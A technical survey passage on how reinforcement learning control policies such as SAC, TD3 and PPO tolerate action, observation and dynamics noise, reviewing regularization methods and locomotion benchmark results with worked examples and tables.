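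The two kinds of entropy correspond to different adversaries. With policy entropy, the worst-case reward depends on how likely an action is in the current state. With state entropy, it also depends on how often the policy visits that state, so the adversary can concentrate on the most visited states. The coefficient determines how concentrated the attack may be. When it is close to zero, the adversary can lower each state's reward by at most ε. When it is very large, only the average reduction over all states has to stay within ε. With two states and ε = 0.5, the adversary could then lower one state's reward by 1 and leave the other unchanged.

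Ashlag and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the return under changed dynamics, and adding policy entropy loosens this bound. They don't claim the bound is tight, and in their experiments policy entropy often helped anyway.

They also prove that no entropy bonus can exactly match the effect of a set of possible changes in dynamics. If a bonus Ω(π, p) did, the worst-case return would equal the ordinary return plus Ω(π, p) for every reward function. When all rewards are zero, both returns are zero, so Ω must be zero too. This is why the results for changes in dynamics, including Eysenbach and Levine's, are bounds, while those for changes in rewards can be exact.

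In experiments on discrete and continuous control tasks, state entropy regularization improved performance when obstacles appeared and did not reduce it under smaller, more uniform disturbances. The advantage shrank when the algorithm had few episodes for estimating the distribution of visited states.

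## Training a deterministic policy to tolerate noise

Training with random actions prepares SAC's mean action for noise. A designer can instead keep the policy deterministic and change what the training averages over or penalizes. Action-robust DDPG does this with a learned adversary. Simpler methods add random errors to the simulator or the critic, penalize abrupt changes in action, or search for weights where small changes have little effect on the return.

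### Which action the program stores

TD3's exploration noise does not teach the actor to avoid a narrow peak, because the program stores the torque that the body executed. Noise counts as part of the environment only if the program stores the policy's command instead. In the example with two bumps and noise of 0.1, the best command is then the centre of the broad bump. Its value is 20% lower than the narrow peak's without noise, but about 70% higher with noise.

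Storing commands is often the natural choice on a real robot, because the program has a record of each command but may have no measurement of the torque the motor delivered. The program must still vary its commands, because a critic trained on only one command per state cannot compare it with others. The critic also needs more data, because noise makes the same command produce different outcomes.

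### Independent and drifting noise

A policy trained under independent errors may not be the best for errors that persist. In the system x′ = 1.2x + u, with the policy u = −kx and independent errors added to u, a gain of k = 1.2 keeps x closest to zero. If the errors drift very slowly, raising the gain to 1.5 reduces the spread of x by 23%, although the same change increases it by 5% when the errors are independent.

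The same nominal scale can also produce different amounts of noise. With the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck settings described earlier, a scale of 0.1 gives a standard deviation of 0.01 on the first step, about 0.09 after 100 steps and 0.18 after 1,000. Gaussian noise with the same scale has a standard deviation of 0.1 throughout.

In 2022, Hollenstein and colleagues compared the two types as exploration noise. They trained DDPG, TD3, SAC and a deterministic variant of SAC on Mountain-Car and five simulated robot tasks, with noise scales from 0.1 to 1.7. Neither type was best on every task, and the scale mattered most. Mountain-Car benefited from large noise, Walker2D needed very little, and an unsuitable setting could prevent learning on Hopper. Larger noise generally led the agent to visit more varied states, but on most tasks this variety was associated with lower performance. Reducing the noise during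 training usually gave better policies and more consistent results across seeds.

These results concern how well agents learn, not how well the finished policies tolerate noisy motors. A decaying noise schedule could be counterproductive for training that tolerance, because it removes the noise just as the policy takes its final form.

### Noisy demonstrations for a humanoid

Noise can also improve the data from which one controller learns to imitate another. In *SCDP*, Carroll, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained an expert with PPO to control a simulated humanoid, then trained a student network on recordings of the expert. They varied the noise added to the expert's actions during recording, and whether they also pushed the robot. In the test, the student had to keep its balance for 15 seconds while random jolts every one to three seconds changed the robot's velocity by up to 0.5 metres per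 second. The table gives success rates.

| Action noise in the data | Standing, no pushes in the data | Walking at 0.5 m/s, no pushes in the data | Standing, pushes in the data | Walking at 0.5 m/s, pushes in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.5% | 24.7% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| 0.06 | 78.4% | 79.4% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| 0.12 | 81.6% | 98.0% | 87.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.18 | 82.4% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 99.4% |
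| 0.24 | 70.0% | 99.6% | 88.2% | 99.1% |

Recordings of the expert made without noise or pushes contain few recoveries for the student to copy. Slight noise moves the robot off the expert's usual path, so the recordings also show how the expert returns to it. Adding this noise raised success from under 33% to over 70% at all three speeds in the study, including walking at 1 metre per second.

Noise of 0.24 lowered scores only when the robot was standing still. Part of that drop may be chance, because the standing scores also vary irregularly when the data include pushes. Pushes alone brought success above 95%, so action noise was not the only way to obtain recoveries, and pushes had the advantage of resembling the test.

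The student receives a short history of readings and actions, so here too the designer must choose which action to store. Carroll and colleagues store the noisy actions that the robot executed, so that the actions in the history match the robot's movements.

The student is a diffusion model, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random sample, so it is not deterministic. The comparison also measures recovery from jolts rather than tolerance of noisy motors. It doesn't show how much the added noise worsens undisturbed walking.

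### Soft DDPG and the narrow interval

*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* builds the noise into the value function of a deterministic policy μ:

Q_σ(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ Q_σ(s′, μ(s′) + σw) ]

where w is standard Gaussian noise. TD3's target policy smoothing averages over the next action in much the same way. In Soft DDPG, the actor also maximizes an average, E[Q_σ(s, μ(s) + σw)], so the noise affects the current action too. Apart from clipping at the torque limits, this is the return of a robot whose motors add independent noise of standard deviation σ to every command.

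The gradient is proportional to

E[ ∇θ μ(s) · (w/σ) Q_σ(s, μ(s) + σw) ]

The algorithm tries random actions around μ(s) and moves the policy towards those with higher values. It does not need the critic's gradient, which may be unreliable or not exist.

The paper illustrates the problem with a task that has one state and actions between −1 and 1. An action earns 1 point if it lies within a small distance of 0.5, and nothing otherwise. The true reward has no slope to follow except at the two edges of this rewarded range, where it jumps. DDPG's critic varied irregularly over the actions, while Soft DDPG's critic captured the rewarded range better.

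Suppose the interval extends 0.05 to either side of 0.5 and the policy currently chooses 0.3. With σ = 0.1, the averaged reward there is 0.06 and rises at a rate of 1.12 per unit of action, so training moves the policy toward 0.5. Once it reaches 0.5, the deterministic policy earns the full point with exact motors, but only 0.38 on average if the motors actually have that noise.

The paper compares Soft DDPG with DDPG on seven tasks, with five seeds each. With the usual rewards, Soft DDPG's average return was lower than DDPG's by 29% on Hopper, 26% on Walker2d and 82% on Humanoid, but more than twice as high on Ant (3,742 against 1,704). When rewards came in discrete steps, Soft DDPG did better on every task except Humanoid. These tests change the reward rather than the motor commands, so they measure the effect on nominal return but not whether the policy tolerates noise better.

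The paper attributes the lower returns to the bias that smoothing introduces. It proves that this bias grows at most in proportion to σ, provided that rewards and transition densities change at a limited rate with the action. (Deterministic simulators have no such densities.)

The printed algorithm suggests two other possible causes. If the critic's values are around 100 and σ is 0.1, a single sample of (w/σ)Q is typically around 1,000, while the slope it helps to estimate may be around 1, so the program has to average away most of the variation. The program also clips the sampled actions at the torque limits, so when the policy is close to +1, the samples are mainly lower torques. If the critic's values are positive and the update doesn't correct for the clipping, it pulls the policy away from the limit even where full torque is best.

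### Penalizing abrupt changes of action

Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, add two penalties to the actor's objective J:

J − λ_T ‖μ(s_t) − μ(s_{t+1})‖ − λ_S ‖μ(s) − μ(s̄)‖

Conditioning for action policy smoothness (CAPS) uses two penalties. The temporal penalty applies to changes between successive actions. The spatial penalty compares the actions in state s and in s̄, a copy of s with Gaussian noise added. It resembles the earlier penalty on the worst reading within a bound ε, but it uses a random reading.

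Both penalties reduce how strongly the policy reacts to its input, so they act most directly against sensor noise. Neither simulates motor noise, which enters after the policy has chosen its action, so against motor noise they affect only how the policy responds to the resulting change of state.

Ordinary training can produce abrupt actions even when nothing disturbs the robot. In a one-dimensional test, the agent had to reach a goal, and its action changed its position directly, so the best action equaled the remaining distance. TD3 learned to switch between values close to the two extreme actions and oscillated around the goal. TD3 with CAPS came much closer to the ideal linear policy.

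Mysore and colleagues trained 11 agents per setting on standard tasks. Their roughness score weights each frequency in the action signal by its amplitude, so a lower score means smoother control. The table gives averages for TD3, with roughness multiplied by 1,000.

| Task | Return, TD3 | Return, TD3 + CAPS | Roughness, TD3 | Roughness, TD3 + CAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −153 | −173 | 43.9 | 5.9 |
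| Lunar lander | 271 | 270 | 37.9 | 16.7 |
| Reacher | −6.5 | −6.3 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Ant | 3,088 | 3,872 | 9.1 | 7.9 |

The pendulum's return fell because the smoother controller took longer to reach the upright position. The gain on Ant is smaller than the standard deviation of either result. On a real quadrotor, the smoother controller used almost 80% less power than an earlier neural-network controller. This comparison also involved a simpler reward, and it tested transfer from simulation to hardware rather than tolerance of a known amount of noise.

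### When smoothing delays a correction

In the scalar system, a penalty on action changes can make a controller worse at handling motor noise. With u = −kx, the next action after a deviation x differs from the current one by k(k − 0.2)x.

| Gain k | Change in action per unit of deviation | Steps to halve a deviation | Spread of x under independent motor noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 1 | 1.00σ |
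| 0.6 | 0.24 | 2 | 1.25σ |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 7 | 2.29σ |

The temporal penalty favours the lowest gain, which leaves the largest errors. At a gain of 0.2, the action and the deviation both stay constant, so a leaning robot would keep leaning. When the body is unstable, corrections have to change quickly, which a strong penalty discourages.

*L2C2* (2022) also warns that too much of CAPS's temporal penalty may prevent the agent from learning the best policy, because the penalty links each action to the next along the whole trajectory. L2C2 keeps a penalty on differences between the actions chosen in nearby states, but sets the size of the neighbourhood from the distance between successive states. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) penalizes changes in the rate at which the action changes, so it penalizes a torque that jumps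 back and forth but not one that rises steadily.

### Lipschitz limits and gradual penalties

A Lipschitz constraint limits the policy's reaction in every direction:

‖μ(s₁) − μ(s₂)‖ ≤ L ‖s₁ − s₂‖

for any two states. Like the earlier penalty on the worst reading, a small L also weakens the response to a real stumble. LipsNet++, a recent method, pursues this by penalizing the slope of the policy during training.

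Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with several smoothness penalties, including their own, CATS. CATS uses only the temporal penalty and raises its weight steadily from zero during training. They trained ten agents per setting with PPO and SAC and tested them using their mean actions. The table gives average returns without noise, then with uniform noise of up to half a standard deviation on each input.

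| Training and task | No penalty | LipsNet++ | CATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 2,658 → 1,343 | 1,878 → 1,228 | 3,002 → 1,743 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 3,510 → 1,652 | 2,344 → 2,109 | 4,071 → 2,427 |
| SAC, Hopper | 2,656 → 1,114 | 2,570 → 1,384 | 3,046 → 1,846 |
| SAC, Walker2d | 4,189 → 2,902 | 4,419 → 3,692 | 4,714 → 3,583 |

With PPO on Walker2d, LipsNet++ kept 90% of its return under the noise, but its return without noise was a third lower than plain PPO's. It outperformed plain PPO only when the noise exceeded about 0.3 standard deviations. CATS had a higher average than the unpenalized agents in all eight comparisons, although many confidence intervals overlapped.

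Increasing the penalty gradually seems important. SAC's return on Ant was 3,656 without a penalty, 2,572 with the full penalty from the start, and 4,251 when the penalty grew gradually. Ahn and colleagues suggest that an early penalty keeps the agent from discovering rewarding actions, while a later one can smooth a gait that already works.

They also explain why a temporal penalty can reduce sensitivity to sensor noise. If two states can lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls the actions in both states towards the action in that next state, and so towards each other. They prove that the average squared difference between two such actions is at most twice the average squared temporal penalty.

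This argument depends on randomness in training. In a deterministic simulator, an agent that always takes the exact action its policy outputs would rarely reach the same state from two different ones. PPO and SAC create the necessary overlap by sampling their actions. TD3's exploration noise might do the same, but the study did not include TD3. On two simpler tasks, adding noise to the next state in the penalty reduced sensitivity further but also reduced the return.

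### Flat regions and tolerance of action errors

The procedure of Rahn and colleagues for rejecting harmful updates needs many test episodes. Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, needs only one extra gradient per update. Lee and Yoon add it to PPO as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of PPO's objective at the current weights θ.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ in the direction that lowers the objective fastest.
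3. Compute the gradient at this worse point.
4. Return to θ and apply that second gradient.

The update therefore improves a bad policy near the current one, which steers training away from narrow peaks in weight space.

Their proposition connects such peaks with errors in the action. Suppose the return stays constant for every weight change no larger than E. If J is the matrix of slopes of the mean action with respect to the weights, these changes shift the action by at most about ‖J‖E. Lee and Yoon conclude that the policy tolerates action errors up to some size Δ, where

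Δ ≤ ‖J‖E + terms of order E²

This is an upper limit on Δ, but a robustness guarantee needs a lower limit. A flat region is evidence about the effect of a particular action error only if a permitted weight change produces that error, and weight changes cannot reproduce every sequence of motor errors.

A policy can become flatter with respect to its weights without changing its behaviour. Suppose one controller computes its torque as θ and another as 0.1θ. With weights of 0.5 and 5, both command a torque of 0.5. A weight change of 0.1 shifts the first torque by 0.1 and the second by only 0.01, but motor noise affects both robots equally.

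Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a version of the result for language models. They allow the reward to fall slightly within the flat region and assume that the reward's slope changes at a limited rate as the action changes. They also treat each episode as a single action, so errors cannot differ from step to step.

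The experiments are better evidence than the proposition. Lee and Yoon trained each method with five seeds and added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2 to the actions, clipped at the torque limits. RARL is the adversarial method described earlier.

| Task | PPO | RARL | PPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,758 → 1,469 | 4,996 → 3,412 | 6,523 → 4,949 |
| Hopper | 3,217 → 1,467 | 2,819 → 1,645 | 3,766 → 2,312 |
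| Walker2d | 4,883 → 607 | 4,020 → 764 | 5,129 → 2,033 |

In these tests, SAM raised PPO's nominal return by 5% to 37%. It also raised the share of that return PPO kept under noise, from 12% to 40% on Walker2d and from 31% to 76% on HalfCheetah, so better nominal performance alone does not explain the improvement under noise. When the torso was 20% heavier than normal, plain PPO's return on Walker2d fell from 4,957 to 782, while the return of PPO with SAM did not fall.

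The comparison with RARL is less reliable because RARL's nominal return on HalfCheetah is 4,996 in the action-noise test but about 6,560 in the mass and friction tests, although nominal conditions should be the same in all three.

SAM is also sensitive to its settings. On Hopper, a distance ρ of 0.01 worked best, 0.005 or less brought little benefit, and 0.05 or more made training unstable. Each training iteration took 20% to 77% longer than with plain PPO, according to the listed times. The policies sampled their actions during training, so the experiments do not show how much SAM would help TD3.

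### Measuring nearness by actions

The example with torques of θ and 0.1θ shows the weakness of measuring distance in weights. Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, instead choose the worst policy among those with similar action distributions. With g for the gradient and ε for the change in the weights, they look for the ε that lowers the objective most, subject to

½ εᵀFε ≤ δ

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small weight change alters the distribution of actions. The solution is a step in the direction −F⁻¹g. As with SAM, the algorithm then computes the gradient at the worse policy and uses it to update the original policy.

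For a Gaussian policy with fixed standard deviation σ, the limit δ allows the mean action to shift by about σ√(2δ), in root mean square over the visited states. Two controllers that behave identically then have the same neighbourhood, even if their weights are scaled differently. A deterministic policy has no such matrix, so a designer using the method with TD3 would have to assume fixed noise around its actions.

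SHAPO is designed to reduce failures during training. In a simplified case, Mani and colleagues show that its modified gradient gives more weight to rare unsafe actions and less to actions already known to be safe. On Safety-Gym and MuJoCo tasks, they report fewer training failures and better task performance than the baselines. Measuring distance by actions worked better than by weights, and applying the method to the actor mattered more than applying it to the critic. These results concern failures during exploration, and a policy that explores safely with precise motors may still perform badly with noisy ones.

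## Locomotion benchmarks under perturbation

The action-noise tests described so far mostly compare versions of one algorithm, such as SAC with different entropy coefficients or PPO with and without SAM. Testing whether a TD3 walker is more fragile than a SAC or PPO walker requires disturbing all three in the same way. Small design choices in such a test can determine which algorithm looks more robust.

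### Disturbing every policy equally

The size of action noise is hard to interpret without the action range. For Gaussian noise, a standard deviation of 0.1 is 5% of the range on Walker2d, where torques run from −1 to 1, but 12.5% on Gymnasium's Humanoid, where actions run from −0.4 to 0.4.

Clipping can favour one algorithm over another. TD3 and SAC actors usually end in a tanh, so their commands never exceed 1. PPO's Gaussian policy usually has no such limit, and the simulator clips whatever it outputs. If PPO commands 1.5 and noise lowers this to 1.3, the motor still delivers 1. The same noise lowers a SAC command of 1 to 0.8. A fair test therefore clips the command, adds the noise, and clips again.

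If SAC samples its actions during the test, its own randomness adds to the motor noise. With SAC's default standard deviation of about 0.09 and motor noise of 0.1, the combined standard deviation is √(0.09² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.13, compared with 0.1 for TD3. Using SAC's mean action removes this difference.

Testing with independent noise is also a poor measure of robustness to persistent errors, which push a slowly recovering walker much further off its gait. A good test therefore adds a constant offset.

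The experimenter must also decide whether to include the noise during training. Adding noise only at test time measures how much noise a trained policy tolerates. Adding it during training also affects how well the algorithm learns, so a low score may come from a poorly trained policy that would do badly even without noise. Training policies with and without noise, and testing each under both conditions, separates the two effects.

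Five training seeds per algorithm are too few for most purposes. With five, a standard t-test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two algorithms' means only if that difference is at least about twice the standard deviation between seeds. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation with the same probability takes about 17 seeds per algorithm. Extra test episodes cannot replace extra seeds, because they only measure the same trained networks more precisely.

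### Return under noise and share of return kept

Even a well-run test can rank two policies in different ways. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Action noise | Policy A: return | Share kept | Falls | Policy B: return | Share kept | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 100% | 0% | 3,000 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 3,000 | 60% | 55% | 2,700 | 90% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 1,500 | 30% | 95% | 2,400 | 80% | 30% |

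At a noise level of 0.1, policy A is more fragile than policy B, losing 40% of its return while B loses only 10%. A's return is still higher, so someone who needs the highest return from a robot with that much noise would choose A, unless falls cause expensive damage. At 0.2, policy B has both the higher return and the smaller percentage loss.

Comparing policies with equal nominal returns can reduce the conflict. For example, one could use an earlier checkpoint of A that earns 3,000, although a half-trained policy may use a different gait from the finished one.

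A useless policy can also score well on the share of return kept under noise. A Walker2d robot that stands still collects about 1,000 points per episode for staying upright, and it may keep nearly all of them when noise is added. Measuring distance travelled would identify such a policy, and counting falls would show whether a low average return comes from slower walking or from a few early failures.

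### Twenty algorithms on one grid

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent comparison, using *RobustRLlib*, a software library with 17 robust methods and six standard ones. They tested 20 of these 23 algorithms on the same set of disturbances, with five training seeds and 20 test episodes per condition, and kept each trained network fixed during the tests.

The library builds on an earlier benchmark, *Robust Gymnasium* (2025). According to Chen and colleagues, that benchmark evaluates four robust algorithms and covers disturbances to observations, actions, transitions and rewards, but not delays. They kept its interface for random disturbances and added others, including adversarial attacks and disturbances whose strength changes over time.

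The standard algorithms that learn through interaction are SAC and PPO. TD3 appears only in an offline form, TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu proposed in 2021. It learns from a fixed set of recordings and minimizes

−λ Q(s, μ(s)) + ‖μ(s) − a‖²

where a is the recorded action and λ = 2.5 divided by the average size of Q. The second term keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, so the actor doesn't simply climb to the critic's highest peak as it does in ordinary TD3. The algorithm also cannot try out its own actions and learn from the results. A difference between TD3+BC and ordinary SAC could therefore come from the data or the imitation term, as well as from determinism.

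On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the common grid changes gravity, the shape of the body or the strength of the motors by 10% to 40%. A weaker motor multiplies every torque by the same factor, so it resembles the constant motor error in the scalar system rather than random noise. Chen and colleagues tested random errors in the torques separately, and only on Hopper:

| Where it enters | Random | Constant or changing over time | Adversarial |
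|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Gaussian noise of 0.10, or uniform noise of up to ±0.10 | An extra 0.05 on every motor | 0.10 against the clipped action, or 0.20 against the command before clipping |
| Observation | Gaussian noise of 0.10 or of a tenth of each input's spread, or uniform noise of up to ±0.10 | None | Maximal action difference attack with ε = 0.02 or 0.05 |
| Dynamics | Small random changes of state at every step | Motors at 80% strength, weakening to 80%, or varying between 80% and 120%; pushes of 60 newtons | None |
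| Timing | Readings up to 16 milliseconds old, or an action delay of 0 or 8 milliseconds | Action delay of 8 milliseconds | None |

They report results as a normalized score,

S = 100 × (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

where R_min and R_max are the published returns of a random and an expert policy on each of the three locomotion tasks. Ten points correspond to a return of about 325 on Hopper, 459 on Walker2d and 1,242 on HalfCheetah. Since the two reference returns do not depend on the algorithm, the score measures return under disturbance and not the share kept. By this measure, policy A in the invented table would lead at a noise level of 0.1.

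### Two winners on Hopper

ATLA-SA-PPO scored best with disturbed actions and observations, and DR-SAC, which is SAC with domain randomization, scored best with disturbed dynamics and timing. ATLA-SA-PPO combines three components described earlier: a learned adversary that alters observations, a penalty on changes in the action, and an LSTM memory, which here covers the last 100 steps.

ATLA-SA-PPO's lead on disturbed actions is surprising, because its training contains no action errors beyond the policy's own randomness. But it had little specialized competition, because the library includes no robust methods that target action errors, such as the two action-robust versions of DDPG. It also trained for about five million steps, compared with two million for PPO and one million for SAC.

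Its memory may also help. Only two of the five action tests use random noise. The other three add a constant offset or push against the chosen action, and a policy that remembers recent movements could learn to recognize and correct these errors. A method can therefore lead the action category without being the best under independent motor noise.

The observation result needs similar caution because the library's implementation of the maximal action difference attack requires a policy without memory. The attack may therefore be weaker against ATLA-SA-PPO, or not apply to it at all.

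DR-SAC benefits from an overlap between training and testing. On the locomotion tasks, it trains with gravity, body shape and motor strength each varying by up to 10%, and the common grid changes the same three properties. The mildest tests are at the edge of its training range, but the strongest go well beyond it. On Hopper, three of the five dynamics tests also change motor strength.

### Delays and combined disturbances

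Chen and colleagues also combined several disturbances on Hopper, using settings from a real humanoid project. They varied friction, mass and motor strength, pushed the torso, added torque noise of 0.06, and delayed each action by one or two steps (8 to 16 milliseconds). They tested ATLA-SA-PPO and RORL, the strongest offline method.

Changes in dynamics lowered the score most, followed by delay, which removed about two-thirds of it, and then torque noise. This order depends on the chosen perturbation sizes, and larger noise or a shorter delay might reverse it. With all three combined, both policies scored less than half of their nominal results.

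The scalar system x′ = 1.2x + u shows why a short delay can be so harmful, and why the best controller changes with the disturbance. With a delay of one step, the controller responds to the previous deviation:

x′ = 1.2x − k × (previous x)

| Gain k | Spread of x under independent motor noise σ | Deviation with a one-step delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.00σ | Grows by about 10% per step |
| 0.96 | 1.03σ | Shrinks by about 2% per step |
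| 0.6 | 1.25σ | Shrinks by about 23% per step |

The growth and shrinkage are averages, because x oscillates around zero. A gain of 1.2 is best under independent noise, but the delay makes it unstable. All three controllers are deterministic, and testing with only one of the two disturbances would lead to choosing the wrong controller for the other.

A policy can also earn a high return even if it often falls. In a further test, Chen and colleagues trained several versions of PPO to control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. The two highest-scoring policies stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes with delayed actions.

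### Noise in a body with 416 muscles

*MSK-Bench* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a full sweep of action noise on many tasks. Its simulated human has 416 muscles, and each algorithm trains a separate policy for each of 22 tasks: six balance tasks, six locomotion tasks, and ten that involve terrain or objects.

The comparison covers PPO, SAC and two algorithms designed for bodies with many muscles. DynSyn-SAC groups muscles with related functions and adjusts the muscles in each group together. DepRL explores with coordinated movements, which a separate controller generates from recent commands and sensor readings. The comparison does not include TD3 or DDPG.

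The noise settings are easy to compare across tasks. Actions range from −1 to 1, and the program adds independent Gaussian noise of up to 0.20, then clips the result. It also adds noise of up to 0.10 to the normalized observations. In the dynamics test, it multiplies each muscle's strength by a separate random factor at the start of each episode. At the highest setting, these factors range from 0.8 to 1.2.

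Noise of 0.20 on a muscle command is not equivalent to the same noise on a Walker2d torque, because muscles respond with a delay that smooths out fast errors, and independent errors in several muscles partly cancel at a joint.

SAC and PPO had no successes on any locomotion task. The following results are the success rates of the other two algorithms, averaged over the six locomotion tasks and listed from no disturbance to the strongest.

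| Algorithm | Action noise, 0 → 0.20 | Observation noise, 0 → 0.10 | Muscle strength, unchanged → ±20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynSyn-SAC | 86% → 53% | 85% → 73% | 79% → 26% |
| DepRL | 42% → 49% | 39% → 30% | 43% → 25% |

DynSyn-SAC has the higher success rate in every column, though barely when muscle strength varies. But under action noise it keeps 62% of its original success rate, while DepRL loses nothing on average. The invented policies A and B also ranked differently on success rate and on the share of it they retained.

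Results also differed by task. At the highest action noise, DynSyn-SAC still led DepRL in running, 68% to 42%. In jumping, it fell from 70% without noise to 0%, while DepRL went from 8% to 10%. Across all 22 tasks, DepRL scored higher overall for action noise, 53 to 47, mainly because it did better on tasks with terrain and objects. This score averages success rates over the tested range of noise, so it too favours policies that do well without noise.

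### One policy, three disturbances

Standing is the simplest task in the set, and it shows how little one kind of robustness may reveal about another:

| Algorithm | No disturbance | Action noise of 0.20 | Observation noise of 0.02 | Muscle strength ±20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 100% | 96% | 0% | 100% |
| DepRL | 94% | 98% | 12% | 4% |
| DynSyn-SAC | 52% | 36% | 46% | 30% |

SAC and DepRL tolerate action noise about equally well, but SAC does far better than DepRL when muscle strength changes. With slight observation noise, DynSyn-SAC performs best and SAC fails every time. SAC may have learned a policy whose actions change steeply with its observations, which would make it much more sensitive to observation noise than to action noise.

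Some of the smaller differences in the benchmark are probably due to chance. Ou and colleagues ran 50 episodes per condition by default, which gives a success rate near 50% a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Each of the three test series starts with a run at zero disturbance, so these three runs should agree, but for DepRL's squatting policy they gave 44%, 24% and 46%. DepRL's apparent improvement under action noise on some tasks may also be due to chance.

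All the released configurations also use the same single seed, so the ranking of two algorithms may depend on one trained network for each.

The success criteria also affect the results. Running requires 15 metres of forward movement, but the listed condition for walking is to last 1,000 steps without the episode ending early, so a robot that stood still would also succeed. PPO's results are hardly informative about robustness, because it succeeded on only one task, chin-ups, and noise cannot lower the success rate of a policy that already fails without it.

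### When the noise is present during training

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, studied whether SAC can learn a task from noisy experience. They trained it for one million steps on three DeepMind Control tasks with added action or observation noise. They added the action noise after SAC chose each action, so the noise became part of the dynamics that SAC learned.

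Mild observation noise strongly reduced SAC's performance in quadruped running and humanoid walking, while action noise noticeably reduced it only at higher levels. This may be because only observation noise hides the exact state from the agent. Bordne and Biedenkapp caution that the levels of the two kinds of noise are not directly comparable, because an action error passes through the body's dynamics before it affects the next state.

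In an earlier study from 2022, Glossop and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested PPO and SAC on a much simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart. According to Bordne and Biedenkapp, noise in the dynamics and observations did much more harm in these tests than noise in the actions. Policies trained with observation noise also did worse than policies trained without it at every noise level tested. Training under a disturbance therefore does not always make a policy more robust to it, and can prevent the agent from learning the task well.

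Bordne and Biedenkapp then tested two ways of helping SAC learn: layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, and resets, which restart the networks from new random weights every 200,000 steps. On average over the tasks, resets alone beat the two combined at every level of observation noise, but the combination was better under action noise.

Unlike the benchmarks, they score a method at each noise level by dividing its lead over a random policy by the best method's lead at that level. Suppose two methods differ by 50 points. If the best method leads a random policy by 800 points, the difference counts as about 6%, but if heavy noise has cut that lead to 100 points, it counts as 50%. This scale makes differences under heavy noise easier to see, but it does not show how much the noise has reduced performance.

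### A learner with a separate recovery controller

In some systems, the trained policy is only part of the controller. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) trains a Gaussian policy with a modified form of PPO. When the robot leaves a region the designer considers safe, a fixed recovery controller takes over and steers it back to a standing posture. The recovery controller may be deterministic and is meant to stay active after training.

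Training a system that switches between a learner and a recovery controller at several levels of action noise cannot isolate the effect of determinism, because the learner uses the same kind of stochastic policy at every level. More noise can also push the robot out of the safe region more often, leaving the recovery controller in charge for more of the time. A lower return might then come from the learner, the recovery controller or the more frequent switches between them. Since a separate network is trained at each noise level, the results also do not show how one fixed policy responds to increasing noise.

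The experiments show why falls should be reported separately. Compared with standard PPO, the method had 255 times fewer falls during training on HalfCheetah and 43 times fewer on Ant, with equal or higher final reward. Daneshmand and colleagues define a fall as a loss of balance that ends the episode. The standard HalfCheetah task does not end episodes this way, so their HalfCheetah returns may not be comparable with those of other studies.

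### Rankings across tasks and disturbances

The most stable ranking is between groups of methods. In Chen and colleagues' common grid, the robust methods averaged higher scores than the standard ones at all four levels of disturbance, although their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the strongest. Part of this lead comes from better underlying algorithms. Compared only with the algorithms they extend, online robust methods that change the learning rule gain an average of 5.5 points, and those that change the training environment gain 6.6. Both 95% intervals lie above zero.

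The ranking of SAC and PPO is less consistent. In the same grid, SAC and other off-policy methods generally scored higher in locomotion, while PPO and other on-policy methods did better in a maze and in car racing. In Ou and colleagues' tests, SAC outperformed PPO on average under all three disturbances but succeeded on only four of the 22 tasks.

Action noise often does less harm than observation noise of the same nominal size, as it did for SAC on two of Bordne and Biedenkapp's tasks and for both SAC and PPO on cart-pole. But DynSyn-SAC is an exception in locomotion. Noise of 0.10 lowered its average success rate from 86% to 66% when added to actions, and from 85% to 73% when added to observations.

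No algorithm performs best under every disturbance in either benchmark. Neither benchmark includes TD3 or DDPG trained through interaction, so the results do not show how these algorithms compare with SAC or PPO under action noise.
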